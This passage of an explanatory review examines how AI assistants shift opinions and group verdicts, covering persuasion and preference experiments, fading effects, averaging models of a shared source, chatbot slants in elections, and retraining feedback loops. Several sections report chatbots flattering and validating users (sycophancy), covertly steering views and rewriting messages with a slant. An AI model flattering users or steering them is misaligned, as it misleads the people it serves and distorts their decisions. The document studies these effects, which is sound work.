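Most persuasion experiments track only the person's opinion, but Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, also tracked the chatbot's. They gave each of 266 people one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to use GPS trackers for their children, and asked how far they agreed. One group then spent at least ten minutes debating with a version of GPT-4o that took the opposite side. Another group debated with a personalised version that also had details such as each person's age, occupation, general opinions and first answer. A control group read a fixed statement of the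 opposing view and could search the web. Everyone then rated their agreement again, and the researchers prompted the chatbot to rate its agreement too.

| Group | Average change in people's ratings | Average change in the chatbot's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed statement | 0.747 | 0 |
| Standard chatbot | 0.869 | 1.190 |
| Personalised chatbot | 0.927 | 1.476 |

Jiang and colleagues measured the size of rating changes on a five-point scale, regardless of direction. After adjusting for topic, the standard chatbot changed people's ratings by 0.122 more than the fixed statement did, and the personalised one by 0.179 more. Neither difference was statistically significant. The standard and personalised chatbots' own shifts were large and clearly significant, at 1.200 and 1.459 respectively after the same adjustment. On average, the chatbot moved towards neutral without changing sides. The gap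 between person and chatbot shrank from about 3.5 points to about 1.7 in both groups, and in most conversations the chatbot moved more than the person. Logical arguments, emotional appeals and personal stories from users each preceded a shift in the chatbot's position about 40% of the time.

The control group also read an opposing argument, and its ratings changed by about three-quarters of a point, so the experiment shows that debating added little to the effect of reading, not that people's opinions are fixed. The measure captures the size of a change but not its direction, so it also counts people who moved further from the chatbot's position and people who just happened to give a different answer the second time.

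Personalisation went with larger shifts on both sides, but the human shift was only about 0.06 of a point larger, and each of the two estimates behind that difference has a standard error of nearly 0.2. The paper gives a final total of 259 people, but the three groups add up to 249.

### Coming to prefer the assistant

The stability test depends on what people prefer after they have lived with an outcome. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring this in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. In two experiments with a final sample of 944 people, they asked participants whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. After a five-minute chat, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The difference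 appeared whether people had originally wanted the AI or a human.

These people resemble the loyal group of nine voters, who came to support whichever option they got. The AI would have won a vote held after everyone had been given the AI, but the human would have won narrowly if everyone had been given a human instead. Some of the change was probably learning, because people found the AI more supportive and less judgmental than they had expected.

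Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned each person to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose an AI to discuss personal matters with, and whether they would choose a human. They could choose both.

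| Topic of daily conversations | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| All participants | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

Everyone in the trial used an AI, so the overall change may partly reflect other events that month. The differences between topics are better evidence, because the researchers assigned topics at random. But they enrolled 2,539 people and excluded many for missing daily tasks or surveys, so the figures describe those who kept going. The figures also measure stated preferences, and nobody tracked whom the participants turned to afterwards.

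According to *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), an updated report found that the assigned conditions had no significant effects on the trial's other outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the researchers did not randomly assign the amount of use, so this does not show that heavier use was the cause. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a shorter experiment in which 992 people asked a model for advice every day for five days. Those with a personalised model came to differ from the rest in how they sought advice and shared information.

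### How long the changes last

Few researchers have followed up with participants after more than a few weeks. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a review of the field, notes that even controlled trials of repeated use typically last only weeks. The follow-ups mostly show effects shrinking over time.

| Measure | Soon after | Later | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with policies after talking to an AI (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 5–10 months |
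| Extra donation after talking to an AI instead of a canvasser (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 14.7 pence | 1.4 pence, not distinguishable from zero | about 4.5 months |
| Attitude to social media (Velez and colleagues) | 0.168 standard deviations | 0.101 standard deviations | 3 weeks |
| Weight on personal interests (Rahman and colleagues) | 0.31 to 0.43 points | −0.06 to 0.08 points | one task |

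Velez and colleagues planned to survey people again four weeks after their main experiment but dropped the plan because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how long the 21-point effect of the open conversation lasts. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found changes in moral judgement that persisted for about two weeks, though only 47 people took part in the follow-up.

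Conversation with an assistant may change people's confidence as well as their opinions. In the experiment in *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, people talked about issues such as housing and immigration with an AI that tried to strengthen or weaken their views. The conversations made people less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but there was no sign that they could make people more confident. Someone who loses confidence may keep the same ranking but be less stubborn in the next discussion.

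A verdict can be unstable if the effects of conversation fade, even if nobody minds living with the outcome. Suppose that 45 of 100 people favour a plan, and that conversations with an assistant shift support by as many points as they shifted agreement with British policies. Support rises to about 58, and the plan wins. Ten months later, support has fallen to about 47, and the plan would lose a second vote. Regular conversations might keep support up, but Velez and colleagues found no clear sign in their weekly surveys that the effects of covert argument built up over time.

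### Comparing effects with margins

Whether any of these shifts would reverse a verdict depends on the margin. In the workshop, the tools plan beats the split plan by three votes to two, so it loses if one supporter changes sides. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each independently have a 1% chance of switching, and Dov and Esther keep their votes. The chance that the plan loses its majority is then about 3%. If Ana, Ben and Carla each have a 21% chance of switching, as in the open conversation about basic income, the chance that the plan loses is about 51%.

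The welfare sum has a wider margin, since the split plan leads the tools plan by 33 points to 22. Suppose an assistant argued for tools and against the split, and ratings moved by about 1.4 points on a ten-point scale, as agreement did in the policy experiments. If all five members raised their rating of the tools plan and lowered their rating of the split plan by that much, the tools plan would win by 29 to 26. Once the effect had faded to 0.19 points, the split plan would lead again by about 32 to 23. None of the experiments had people compare their own share of something with another person's, so they provide no effect size to compare with the margin of an envy test.

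In a large vote, a 1-point shift can reverse only a close result, and only if enough people move the same way. In a vote of a million people, for example, 503,000 might favour a plan and 497,000 oppose it. If an assistant argues only with the supporters and 1% of them switch, the plan drops to 497,970 votes and loses. If it argues against everyone's existing view, as the covert assistant did, and 1% of the opponents switch too, the plan gets 502,940 votes and still wins.

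A 21-point shift could overturn even a 60–40 result if people moved in the same direction. Velez and colleagues had their assistant push people in opposite directions. But the default summaries in the Yale study moved readers in one direction on average, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all moved people's values in the same direction.

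## An assistant as one source consulted by many people

A slant in one assistant's advice can reach everyone who consults it. Researchers built most models of opinion change for groups of *peers*, who influence one another in the same way and whose preferences all count in the final decision. The workshop's five members are peers, but their assistant is not, so it may affect a vote in ways that a sixth member could not.

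### How an assistant differs from a peer

An assistant receives no share of what the group divides. If Carla talks the others into the tools plan and then finds that she rarely borrows anything, she has a reason to change her mind and will probably tell them. The assistant doesn't use the tools, so it gets this information only if somebody mentions it. It also has no vote to lose, so it lacks the grievance that made Esther refuse to compromise. Its advice may be more impartial than Carla's because it has no stake in the result, although its developer may have interests of its own.

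Nobody counts the assistant's preferences either. Esther's influence weight of 5/7 was far more than her fair share, but she was at least a member of the workshop. When an assistant shifts everyone's views, part of the result comes from outside the electorate. Majority rule doesn't prevent this, because it treats all voters alike however they reached their decisions.

One model can hold a huge number of conversations at once, while a peer can talk to only a few people in an evening. About half of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they use chatbots (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). Far fewer may use them for politics. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) cites surveys in which between 8% and 40% of American adults had used AI for election information, depending on the question.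 *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) found political content in 3.9% of the 4.30 million conversations it classified from public datasets. People mostly wanted information or help with a text or document. These datasets don't represent all users, but they suggest that most conversations give an assistant little opportunity to affect a vote.

Peers also carry what they hear into their next conversation. If Ben persuades Carla at lunch, she may argue differently with Dov at dinner. An assistant may give way to Ben too, but Dov will normally start with the same model, whose general leanings haven't changed.

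The developer, however, can change those leanings for everyone at once, sometimes with one line of instructions. Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, describe a chatbot's character as the product of central decisions about its training data, fine-tuning, hidden instructions and governing documents. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, examined a feature on the social network X that uses the chatbot Grok to explain posts. They reproduced it with X's published instructions and ran it on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion. Of the claims Grok wrote about pro-choice posts, 35% supported the post, compared with more than half for pro-life posts.

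X's instructions contained four guidelines, and the researchers removed each in turn. One called for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". It accounted for about 20 points of an estimated 24-point difference in support, and without it the researchers found no statistically significant bias. The test covered only one topic, used posts from 2016, and measured what Grok wrote, not whether reading it changed anyone's mind.

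### The same push on a hundred people

A small push can reverse a vote if enough people receive it. Suppose 100 people vote on a plan, and each votes yes if their support is at least 0.5. They all consult a source whose position is 0.6, and each moves one fifth of the way towards it.

| People | Support before | Support after | Vote before | Vote after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 0.7 | 0.68 | yes | yes |
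| 12 | 0.48 | 0.504 | no | yes |
| 45 | 0.2 | 0.28 | no | no |
| All 100 | average 0.449 | average 0.479 | 43–57 | 55–45 |

The 12 people in the middle decide the result, although their support rises by only 0.024. The plan's strongest supporters become slightly less keen. Average support stays below 0.5, so a rule that compared the average with that threshold would reject the plan both times. Mild support from the source would have been enough, since any position of at least 0.58 would have moved the 12 across the threshold.

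Now suppose that each of the 12 moves by the same 0.024 but in a random direction, as they might after talking to 12 different friends. About six of them would reach 0.504, and the plan would most likely lose by about 49 to 51. It needs at least eight of the 12 for a majority, and the chance of that is about 19%. In a population a thousand times larger with the same proportions, more than 7,000 of the 12,000 people in the middle would have to move up. That would almost never happen by chance, because independent shifts, unlike a shared one, tend to cancel out as a group grows.

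The common push reverses the vote only because the middle group starts close to the threshold. If those 12 people had started at 0.45 instead of 0.48, the same source would have moved them only to 0.48, and nobody's vote would have changed.

The result also depends on how many people consult the source. If only 40% of the people in the middle did, about five would switch, and the plan would lose 48 to 52. If 8% did, about one would switch. The 12 also need to gain 2 points on a 100-point scale, which is much less than people moved in openly persuasive conversations but more than they moved in eight weeks of covert argument.

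If all 100 people consulted the assistant again and moved another fifth of the way, average support would reach 0.503, and even the rule based on the average would approve the plan. After seven conversations, everyone would vote yes. This assumes that each conversation has the same proportional effect and that none of it fades in between, but the effects in the follow-up studies mostly did fade.

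A common source also weakens a standard argument for trusting majorities on questions of fact. Condorcet's jury theorem concerns voters who choose between two answers. If they judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the chance of a correct majority approaches certainty as the group grows. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) studies voters who each copy, with probability π, the choice of an "opinion leader" who does not vote.

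Suppose that voters who rely on their own judgement are right 65% of the time, and that each voter follows the opinion leader with probability π. If the leader is wrong, the expected share of correct votes is 0.65 × (1 − π), which falls below one half once π exceeds about 0.23. Above that level, the majority in a very large electorate is right if the leader is right and wrong if the leader is wrong, so it is no more reliable than the leader alone.

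Dependence this strong might be hard to notice. Karge shows that if the leader is exactly as reliable as the voters, the correlation between any two people's votes is π², which is only about 0.05 at the threshold in this example. The theorem is about correct answers, not fair outcomes, but a shared mistake about a fact, such as how soon the workshop's lathe will fail, could determine which plan people call fair.

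### When people also influence one another

People who use the same AI system also talk to one another, which can magnify its effect. Tsirtsis and colleagues studied this with an AI that edits the messages people exchange. In their experiments, nine language models rewrote social media posts and arguments on contested topics, instructed to preserve the original voice and meaning. All nine introduced slants, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism. The researchers measured the slants with automatic classifiers rather than human readers.

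They then added such an AI to the Friedkin–Johnsen model of averaging with stubbornness:

x_i(t + 1) = θ_i x_i(0) + (1 − θ_i) × [w_i1 f(x_1(t)) + … + w_in f(x_n(t))].

As before, θ_i is person i's stubbornness and w_ij is the weight that i puts on person j. The new function f turns the view a person holds into the view that others perceive after the AI has edited the message. If f(x) = x, the AI changes nothing and the model reduces to the ordinary one.

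The simplest slanted version is f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν, where m is the weight the original view keeps and ν is the view towards which the AI pulls everything. Putting this into the update rule adds the term (1 − θ_i)(1 − m)ν. This term has the same effect as an extra person whom everybody hears and who always holds the view ν, so Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor".

To see how much the network magnifies the slant, suppose that everyone is equally stubborn and has the same influence weight. Let A₀ be the average starting view and A the average once views have settled. Averaging the update rule over everyone gives

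A = θA₀ + (1 − θ)[mA + (1 − m)ν].

Without the AI, the average would have stayed at A₀. Solving for the difference gives

A − A₀ = (1 − θ) / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − m)] × (1 − m)(ν − A₀).

The last part, (1 − m)(ν − A₀), is how far the average would move if the AI edited everyone's starting view once. The fraction in front is the amplification, which is 0.7/0.44, or about 1.59, when stubbornness is 0.3 and m = 0.8.

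The 100 people above moved one fifth of the way towards 0.6, which is the same as applying this f with m = 0.8 and ν = 0.6. A single edit would raise the average by 0.030. Continued discussion through the AI would raise it by 0.048, to 0.497, just short of 0.5. With stubbornness of 0.25, however, the average would end at 0.505, and the verdict under the rule based on average support would change as well.

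The slant grows because views that have already shifted go through the AI again each time people pass them on. Stubbornness limits this growth. With m = 0.8, discussion magnifies the slant only if stubbornness is below about 0.44. Above that, people are so attached to their starting views that the average moves less than a single edit would move it.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on real social networks, including part of Twitter with about 80,000 users. They estimated f from the edits that one of Google's Gemma models made to posts about abortion, and had 60% of users adopt the AI. The long-run shift in average opinion was up to 8.9 times the effect of a single edit, the largest ratio across the settings they tried. A large ratio doesn't necessarily mean a large change in opinion, because in the simple formula amplification is strongest when each edit is slight. With stubbornness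 of 0.1 and m = 0.99, for example, amplification is about 8.3, but the average opinion moves only about 8% of the distance to ν.

The workshop's assistant gives private advice and doesn't edit messages, so these results have to be extended to cover it. Much depends on when people consult it. If all 100 people talk to the assistant once, then start a discussion from their new views in which everyone has equal influence, the discussion preserves the average, so there is no amplification. If they instead go back to the assistant after every round and move one fifth of the way towards it each time, the same algebra gives an amplification of 1/0.44, or about 2.27, and the average ends at 0.517. The first case is probably closer to most real decisions, since few people would consult an assistant that often about a single vote.

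### A participant that never changes its position

Influence also depends on whether the source listens in return. Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, studies AI models that each have preferences of their own and repeatedly revise their positions after observing one another. In one arrangement, a central model is linked to any number of others. Each of the others gives it a weight of a, and it gives them a total weight of b. Its influence weight is then

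a / (a + b).

The formula doesn't depend on the number of other models. If each of them gives the central model twice as much weight as it gives all of them combined, the central model's influence is 2/3, whether there are ten others or ten thousand. An average member's influence would be 1/11 with ten others and 1/10,001 with ten thousand. As b approaches zero, the central model's influence approaches 1.

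In this theory, though, the models' preferences never change. Only their positions change, meaning how likely they are to choose each option. An example from the paper shows why this matters. The central model strongly prefers option A, valuing it at 6 and B at 0. Two other models mildly prefer B, valuing it at 1 and A at 0. A third option matters little. The central model has an influence weight of 1/4, and the other two have 3/8 each.

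If the models score options by these values and keep moving towards one another's positions, they all end up choosing A. A's weighted total is 1/4 × 6 = 1.5, while B's is 3/4 × 1 = 0.75. If they instead score each option by how often it would beat the others' current choices, the strength of the central model's preference counts for much less, and they settle on B. This resembles the difference between the welfare sum and majority rule. As in the workshop's Borda discussion, the difference comes from how the participants influence one another.

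Now suppose that the central model never updates, and that the other two score options by value and each give it a weight of 0.2. In DeGroot's model, they would eventually adopt its position completely. In Vojnović's model, they add their own preferences again in every round, so they end with a compromise. Each counts its own preference 1/0.2 = 5 times and the central model's once. This gives A a score of 6 and B a score of 5, or probabilities of 71% and 26%. The other two models lean towards A, although their own preferences favour B. They would lean towards B if they gave the central model a weight below 1/6.

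If people behave like this, an assistant could change how they vote without changing what they want. A fairness test based on their underlying preferences would give the same result before and after the conversation, even if the result of a test based on their ballots changed.

It is unknown whether people behave like this. Vojnović tested part of the theory with three copies of a small language model, each trained to favour a different quality in an answer. On prompts where weighted and unweighted totals favoured different answers, the group ended up favouring the predicted answer 94% of the time in one set-up and 93% in the other. But the test involved no people, and all three models kept updating, so it doesn't cover a participant that never changes.

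### Newspapers and broadcasters

Many people got information from the same newspapers and broadcasters long before chatbots existed. These sources reach millions of people and have no vote, and an owner can change a paper's editorial line. Researchers have modelled them for years, and *Opinion dynamics* (2016), a review of the field, has a section on mass media as outside information acting on a population. The vote among the 100 people would have the same result if the source at 0.6 were a newspaper.

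*The Impact of External Sources on the Friedkin-Johnsen Model* (Out, Tu and colleagues, 2024) shows how strongly a source consulted by many people can influence a group. Suppose that everyone gives equal weight to their own starting view, the current views of nine friends, and a newspaper whose position is fixed at 20% above the group's starting average. The newspaper has only one eleventh of the weight, but it raises the group's average by 10%, half the distance to its own position. The friends have no other source of information, so they pass on an equal mixture of people's starting views and the newspaper's position.

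The result is the same for a hundred people or a million. If the newspaper instead revised its position in response to its readers, as a peer would, it could raise the total by at most 1.2% in a group of 100 and by about 0.0001% in a group of a million. A newspaper or assistant that doesn't revise its position in this way therefore has much more influence than a peer with the same starting view.

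Out and colleagues proved that two rival newspapers leave the group's average unchanged if they pull equally hard in opposite directions and have equal numbers of readers. If one has 60% of the readers, the average in the example moves by 2%. This shift can build up over a series of issues if people carry their views from the end of one discussion into the next and the newspapers stay 20% above and below the new average. Starting from 0.5, the average would pass 0.83 after about 26 issues.

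*Opinion Dynamics with Memory Loss and Communication Delays* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about bots that try to influence a network. It gives a strength above which one bot can shift the whole network, whatever the network's shape, and an exact condition under which several competing bots cancel each other out. Competition therefore helps only if the sources push opinions in different directions.

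Assistants from rival companies may share similar slants. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that language models from different families had largely similar slants across topics, possibly because their training data overlap. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) describes an experiment during Japan's February 2026 election in which researchers gave voter profiles to five models from three companies. The models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to profiles with left-leaning policy views. The researchers attributed this to the information that the models could access. If so, switching to a competitor would have made little difference to a left-leaning voter seeking a recommendation.

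A common source can also distort an election without favouring one side. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority compared chatbots with established online voting aids. The chatbots ranked the far-right PVV first in 30% of cases and the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in 25%, DutchNews.nl (2025) reported. One chatbot chose one of these two parties first in more than 80% of cases, according to the University of Amsterdam (2025). Several other parties hardly ever came first, even when a voter's positions matched theirs perfectly. These recommendations might roughly cancel out between left and right, but a party in the middle would lose voters to both sides.

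More recent evidence suggests that chatbots have become more cautious, though the tests differ too much to show a clear trend. Catalan News' *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (2026) reports on a study in which chatbots generally avoided expressing a preference, with Grok and ChatGPT the most likely to express one. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's tests just before the 2026 American midterms, ChatGPT recommended a vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. If an assistant that rarely recommends a vote pushed many users in the same direction, it would have to do so mainly through what it emphasises or leaves out.

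The comparison with newspapers is weakest when it comes to privacy. A newspaper gives its readers the same text, so critics can quote it and rivals can reply. Zu describes conversations with AI as one-to-one exchanges centred on a task, with no audience. The contrast isn't absolute, because people also read newspapers alone and sometimes publish their chats. But Ana could show Ben a newspaper article that favoured the split plan, whereas if the workshop's assistant began to favour it, each member would see only their own conversation and might not notice the pattern unless all five compared what it had told them.

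## An assistant that adapts to its users and is retrained on their words

If the workshop's members compared their conversations, they might find that the assistant had favoured tools when talking to Ana and courses when talking to Dov. An assistant can move towards each user's position separately, as the chatbot did in Jiang and colleagues' debates. Researchers call the tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users *sycophancy*.

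*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) compared models' replies with and without information about the user. In debates, the personalised reply was more open to the user's opinion in about 70% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. Basic demographic details alone produced most of the effect.

Even in the extreme case, where an assistant has no position and simply repeats what each user already thinks, it can affect a group's decision.

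### An assistant that only echoes

The results below are derivations from the averaging models, not findings about users. Suppose that person i in DeGroot's model gives a weight of a_i to an assistant that repeats i's current view, and divides the remaining 1 − a_i among the group in the same proportions as before:

x_i(t + 1) = a_i x_i(t) + (1 − a_i) × [w_i1 x_1(t) + … + w_in x_n(t)].

If everyone gives the assistant the same weight (below 1), the group reaches the same shared view but takes longer. In the earlier three-person example, one round of discussion turned a two-to-one rejection into unanimous approval. If all three give the echo a weight of 0.8, the same change takes three rounds. Their shared view still ends at 0.733, but if they vote after two rounds, they will reject the plan.

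Unequal weights change the shared view itself. Let π_i be person i's influence weight without the assistant and π′_i the weight with it. Adding the echo to the earlier equation for influence weights gives

π′_i = a_i π′_i + the sum over all j of (1 − a_j) π′_j w_ji.

Moving a_i π′_i to the left shows that the quantities (1 − a_i)π′_i satisfy the same equation as the original influence weights. They are therefore proportional to them, which gives

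π′_i ∝ π_i / (1 − a_i),

rescaled so that the weights add up to 1.

Suppose that two people with equal influence start with opinions of 0.7 and 0.2. Without an assistant they converge on 0.45, and both reject a plan that needs 0.5. Now suppose the first person uses an assistant that echoes their opinion, and gives that echo a weight of 0.5, while the second doesn't use one. The assistant contributes no arguments, but it makes the first person's opinion change less in response to the second's, which gives the first twice the second's influence. They converge on 0.533, and both approve the plan.

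The echo has the same effect as extra weight on one's own view. *On the Analysis of the DeGroot-Friedkin Model with Dynamic Relative Interaction Matrices* (2017) contains the same formula for a group in which people put different weights on their own views. In that model, people adjust this weight after each issue to match the influence they just had. *Modification of Social Dominance in Social Networks by Selective Adjustment* (2017) cites a result that, in most networks, these weights settle at the same values wherever they start. A single boost to someone's confidence would then fade over a series of issues, but the result doesn't cover an assistant that echoes that person on every issue.

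In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, echoing preserves more disagreement. A person with stubbornness θ who gives the echo a weight of a ends up where a person with stubbornness

θ / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − a)]

would have ended up without it. In the three-person example, the plan still passed when everyone had a stubbornness of 0.5. An echo with a weight of 0.5 raises everyone's effective stubbornness to 2/3. Persons 2 and 3 then stop at 0.477, and the plan loses by two to one.

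Real assistants probably combine some echoing with a slant of their own. In the earlier example, 100 people each moved one fifth of the way towards a source at 0.6, which turned a 43–57 defeat into a 55–45 win. If half of what they heard had been an echo, they would have moved only a tenth of the way. The 12 people in the middle would have gone from 0.48 to 0.492, and the plan would still have lost. A second conversation would have taken them past 0.5, so sycophancy delays the effect of a common slant but doesn't remove it.

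### An assistant that remembers

An assistant with a memory can repeat what a user used to think. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model an assistant that keeps a record of its user's values and pulls the user towards it. In each round, the record closes a fraction λ of the gap to the user's current values, and the user closes a fraction α of the gap to the record. The user also learns from experience, closing a fraction w of the gap to the values that would best suit their circumstances. They compare the record to the starting view that anchors a person in the Friedkin–Johnsen model, except that the record moves.

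Suppose that circumstances change steadily, so that the best-suited values move by v in each round. Leaving out random changes and differences between people, the update rules imply that the user eventually trails behind by

(v/w) × (1 + α/λ).

Without the assistant, the lag would be v/w. If α and λ are both 0.1, the assistant doubles it. If the record updates more slowly, with λ = 0.02, the assistant makes the lag six times as long. The tools plan could then keep its majority well after the members would otherwise have noticed that courses suited them better.

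Tomašev and colleagues also assume that people use an assistant more when its record matches their values. This can create what they call a trust trap, in which the user and the assistant agree but neither fits the user's circumstances. They assume how strongly the assistant influences users rather than estimating it from user data.

### Why agreement can make people more extreme

Averaging can entrench views but can't make them more extreme than the most extreme view in the group. A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest numbers that go into it, and repeating a view adds no new number. *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization* (2012) shows that repeated averaging always leaves opinions less divergent than at the start, even if people listen mainly to others like themselves.

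Extreme views therefore need another cause. The assistant might state a stronger version of the user's view, or people might give more weight to evidence that supports what they already think, which researchers call *biased assimilation*. According to the review *Opinion dynamics*, biased assimilation can push a group's opinions further apart if its members also associate mostly with similar people.

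People may also treat agreement as fresh evidence. Suppose Ana is 60% sure that the old lathe will fail within a year. The assistant agrees, and she thinks it is twice as likely to agree when she is right as when she is wrong. Her confidence should rise to 75%, and two more rounds of agreement would take it to 86% and then 92%. If she knew that the assistant agreed with everyone, she would stay at 60%. UNU's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a model in which a sycophantic chatbot can make even an ideally rational user more and more confident.

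### Experiments with agreeable chatbots

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people, covering gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Brief conversations with a chatbot instructed to agree with participants made their attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged their views made them less extreme and less certain.

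Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, explains that the third experiment separated the effects of facts and validation by having some chatbots present facts and others only validate or disagree. One-sided facts were the main reason participants' views became more extreme and certain, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Participants regarded the sycophantic chatbot as unbiased and the challenging one as highly biased, so they may not have discounted the agreement as Ana would if she knew the assistant agreed with everyone.

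Sycophancy can also affect how people judge their own conduct. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total, including one in which participants discussed a past conflict of their own in a live chat with a chatbot. According to the 2025 version of the paper, those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 1.06 points more in the right and were about 0.51 points less willing to repair the relationship. If Ana and Dov quarrelled over a broken drill and each consulted such an assistant, both might become surer that the other had been unfair.

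These experiments mostly show what a chatbot does when researchers tell it to be sycophantic. The conflict study compared a sycophantic chatbot with one designed to avoid sycophancy, so it doesn't show how either compares with having no conversation. Rathje and colleagues also tested a chatbot without special instructions, and it had no effect on attitudes, according to *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026).

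Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment is closer to ordinary use, and its result was the opposite of what most people in the field expected. They had 1,510 Americans each make ten decisions from a set of 30. In one decision, participants chose how much of a competition winner's prize to give to the loser, knowing there was a 75% chance that performance had decided the winner and a 25% chance that a coin flip had. Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning. They then either decided straight away, talked for about three minutes to a chatbot resembling ChatGPT, or talked to a version instructed to be more supportive.

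The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the participant's leaning. But it brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Their choices were on average 1.03 standard deviations apart without a conversation and 0.81 after one. The more sycophantic version left them about 1.00 apart, statistically indistinguishable from no conversation. Of 249 experts the researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

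People's choices probably converged because they learned something. They made smaller errors on questions with a correct answer, and their choices converged more when the chatbot raised more opposing arguments. People who used AI at least weekly also converged more, perhaps because they had learned to discount its agreement. Moral decisions, such as the one about the prize, did not differ significantly from the rest. On average, the two sides moved towards each other by similar amounts, so a rule that depends on the average choice might give the same result even though people disagree less.

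Political attitudes may behave differently from these decisions, as Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge, because people care more about which side they are on. But the two sets of results are compatible if ordinary assistants still provide enough opposing information to outweigh their flattery. All 102 other models the researchers tested raised more supporting than opposing considerations, but there had been no significant trend towards more sycophancy since 2024.

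Agreement also tends to change fewer minds than disagreement. In an experiment with 83 people reported in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 33% changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that reinforced it, 31% after a balanced one, and 59% after one that opposed it. The samples were too small to show a significant difference between the reinforcing and opposing chatbots. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry in a simulation and suggests that this is partly because people who already hold a strong view have little room to move further in the same direction.

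Over longer periods, sycophancy could also change whom people listen to. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, reports five studies with 3,075 people, one lasting three weeks. If people find talking to one another harder and less rewarding, they may give less weight to their peers and more to the assistant, which would raise a_i in the averaging model. The studies did not measure these weights.

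### When users' views return through training

Users can also influence one another through an assistant if developers train its next version on what users write. This takes longer than a conversation, and the result depends on whose words the developers use.

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds such an assistant to DeGroot's model. In each round, the assistant's position becomes a mixture of its previous position and an average of people's current views, weighted by each person's share of the training data. People then mix the assistant's position with the views of those around them.

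Suppose that two thirds of a population belong to a majority group and one third to a minority, and that people are four times as likely to be connected to someone in their own group as to someone in the other. Majority members start with a support of 0.58 for a plan and minority members with 0.2, and the plan needs 0.5. Everyone gives the assistant a weight of 0.2, and the assistant's position moves halfway towards the latest average in each round. The model then gives these results:

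| Training data | Majority group's influence weight | Shared view | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 75% | 0.485 | against |
| Half from each group | 64% | 0.444 | against |
| In proportion to population | 71% | 0.471 | against |
| Majority group only | 86% | 0.526 | for |

If every person had equal influence, the majority would have 67% of the total and the shared view would be 0.453. Proportional training brings the whole group closer to these values than discussion alone does, but training only on the majority's words leaves it further from them than discussion alone.

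A developer would find it hard to choose the right weights in advance. Acemoglu and colleagues studied segregated populations with a wide range of levels of segregation and reliance on the assistant. They proved that if the assistant updates too quickly, almost no choice of training weights improves on having no assistant across the whole range. The data already reflect the network's distortions and the assistant's earlier influence, and fast updating feeds both back before they can even out. If updating is slow enough, some weights help in every case.

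### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop could make a whole population permanently confident in a false belief. In their model, one AI advises a group of users who don't talk to one another. Each user repeatedly measures an unknown quantity, such as how long a lathe will last, and combines the measurements with the AI's estimate. The AI forms its estimate by combining the users' estimates.

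Users mistakenly treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence. It already contains their own earlier estimates, so they count the same measurements again. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence and passes it on to everyone.

Whether this gets out of hand depends on trust. Let λ₁ be the fraction of a user's stated confidence that the AI accepts, and λ₂ the fraction of the AI's confidence that each user accepts. One unit of confidence in one user's estimate adds λ₁ to the AI's confidence, and then λ₁λ₂ to the confidence of each of the N − 1 users. After a round trip, the unit has become

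(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

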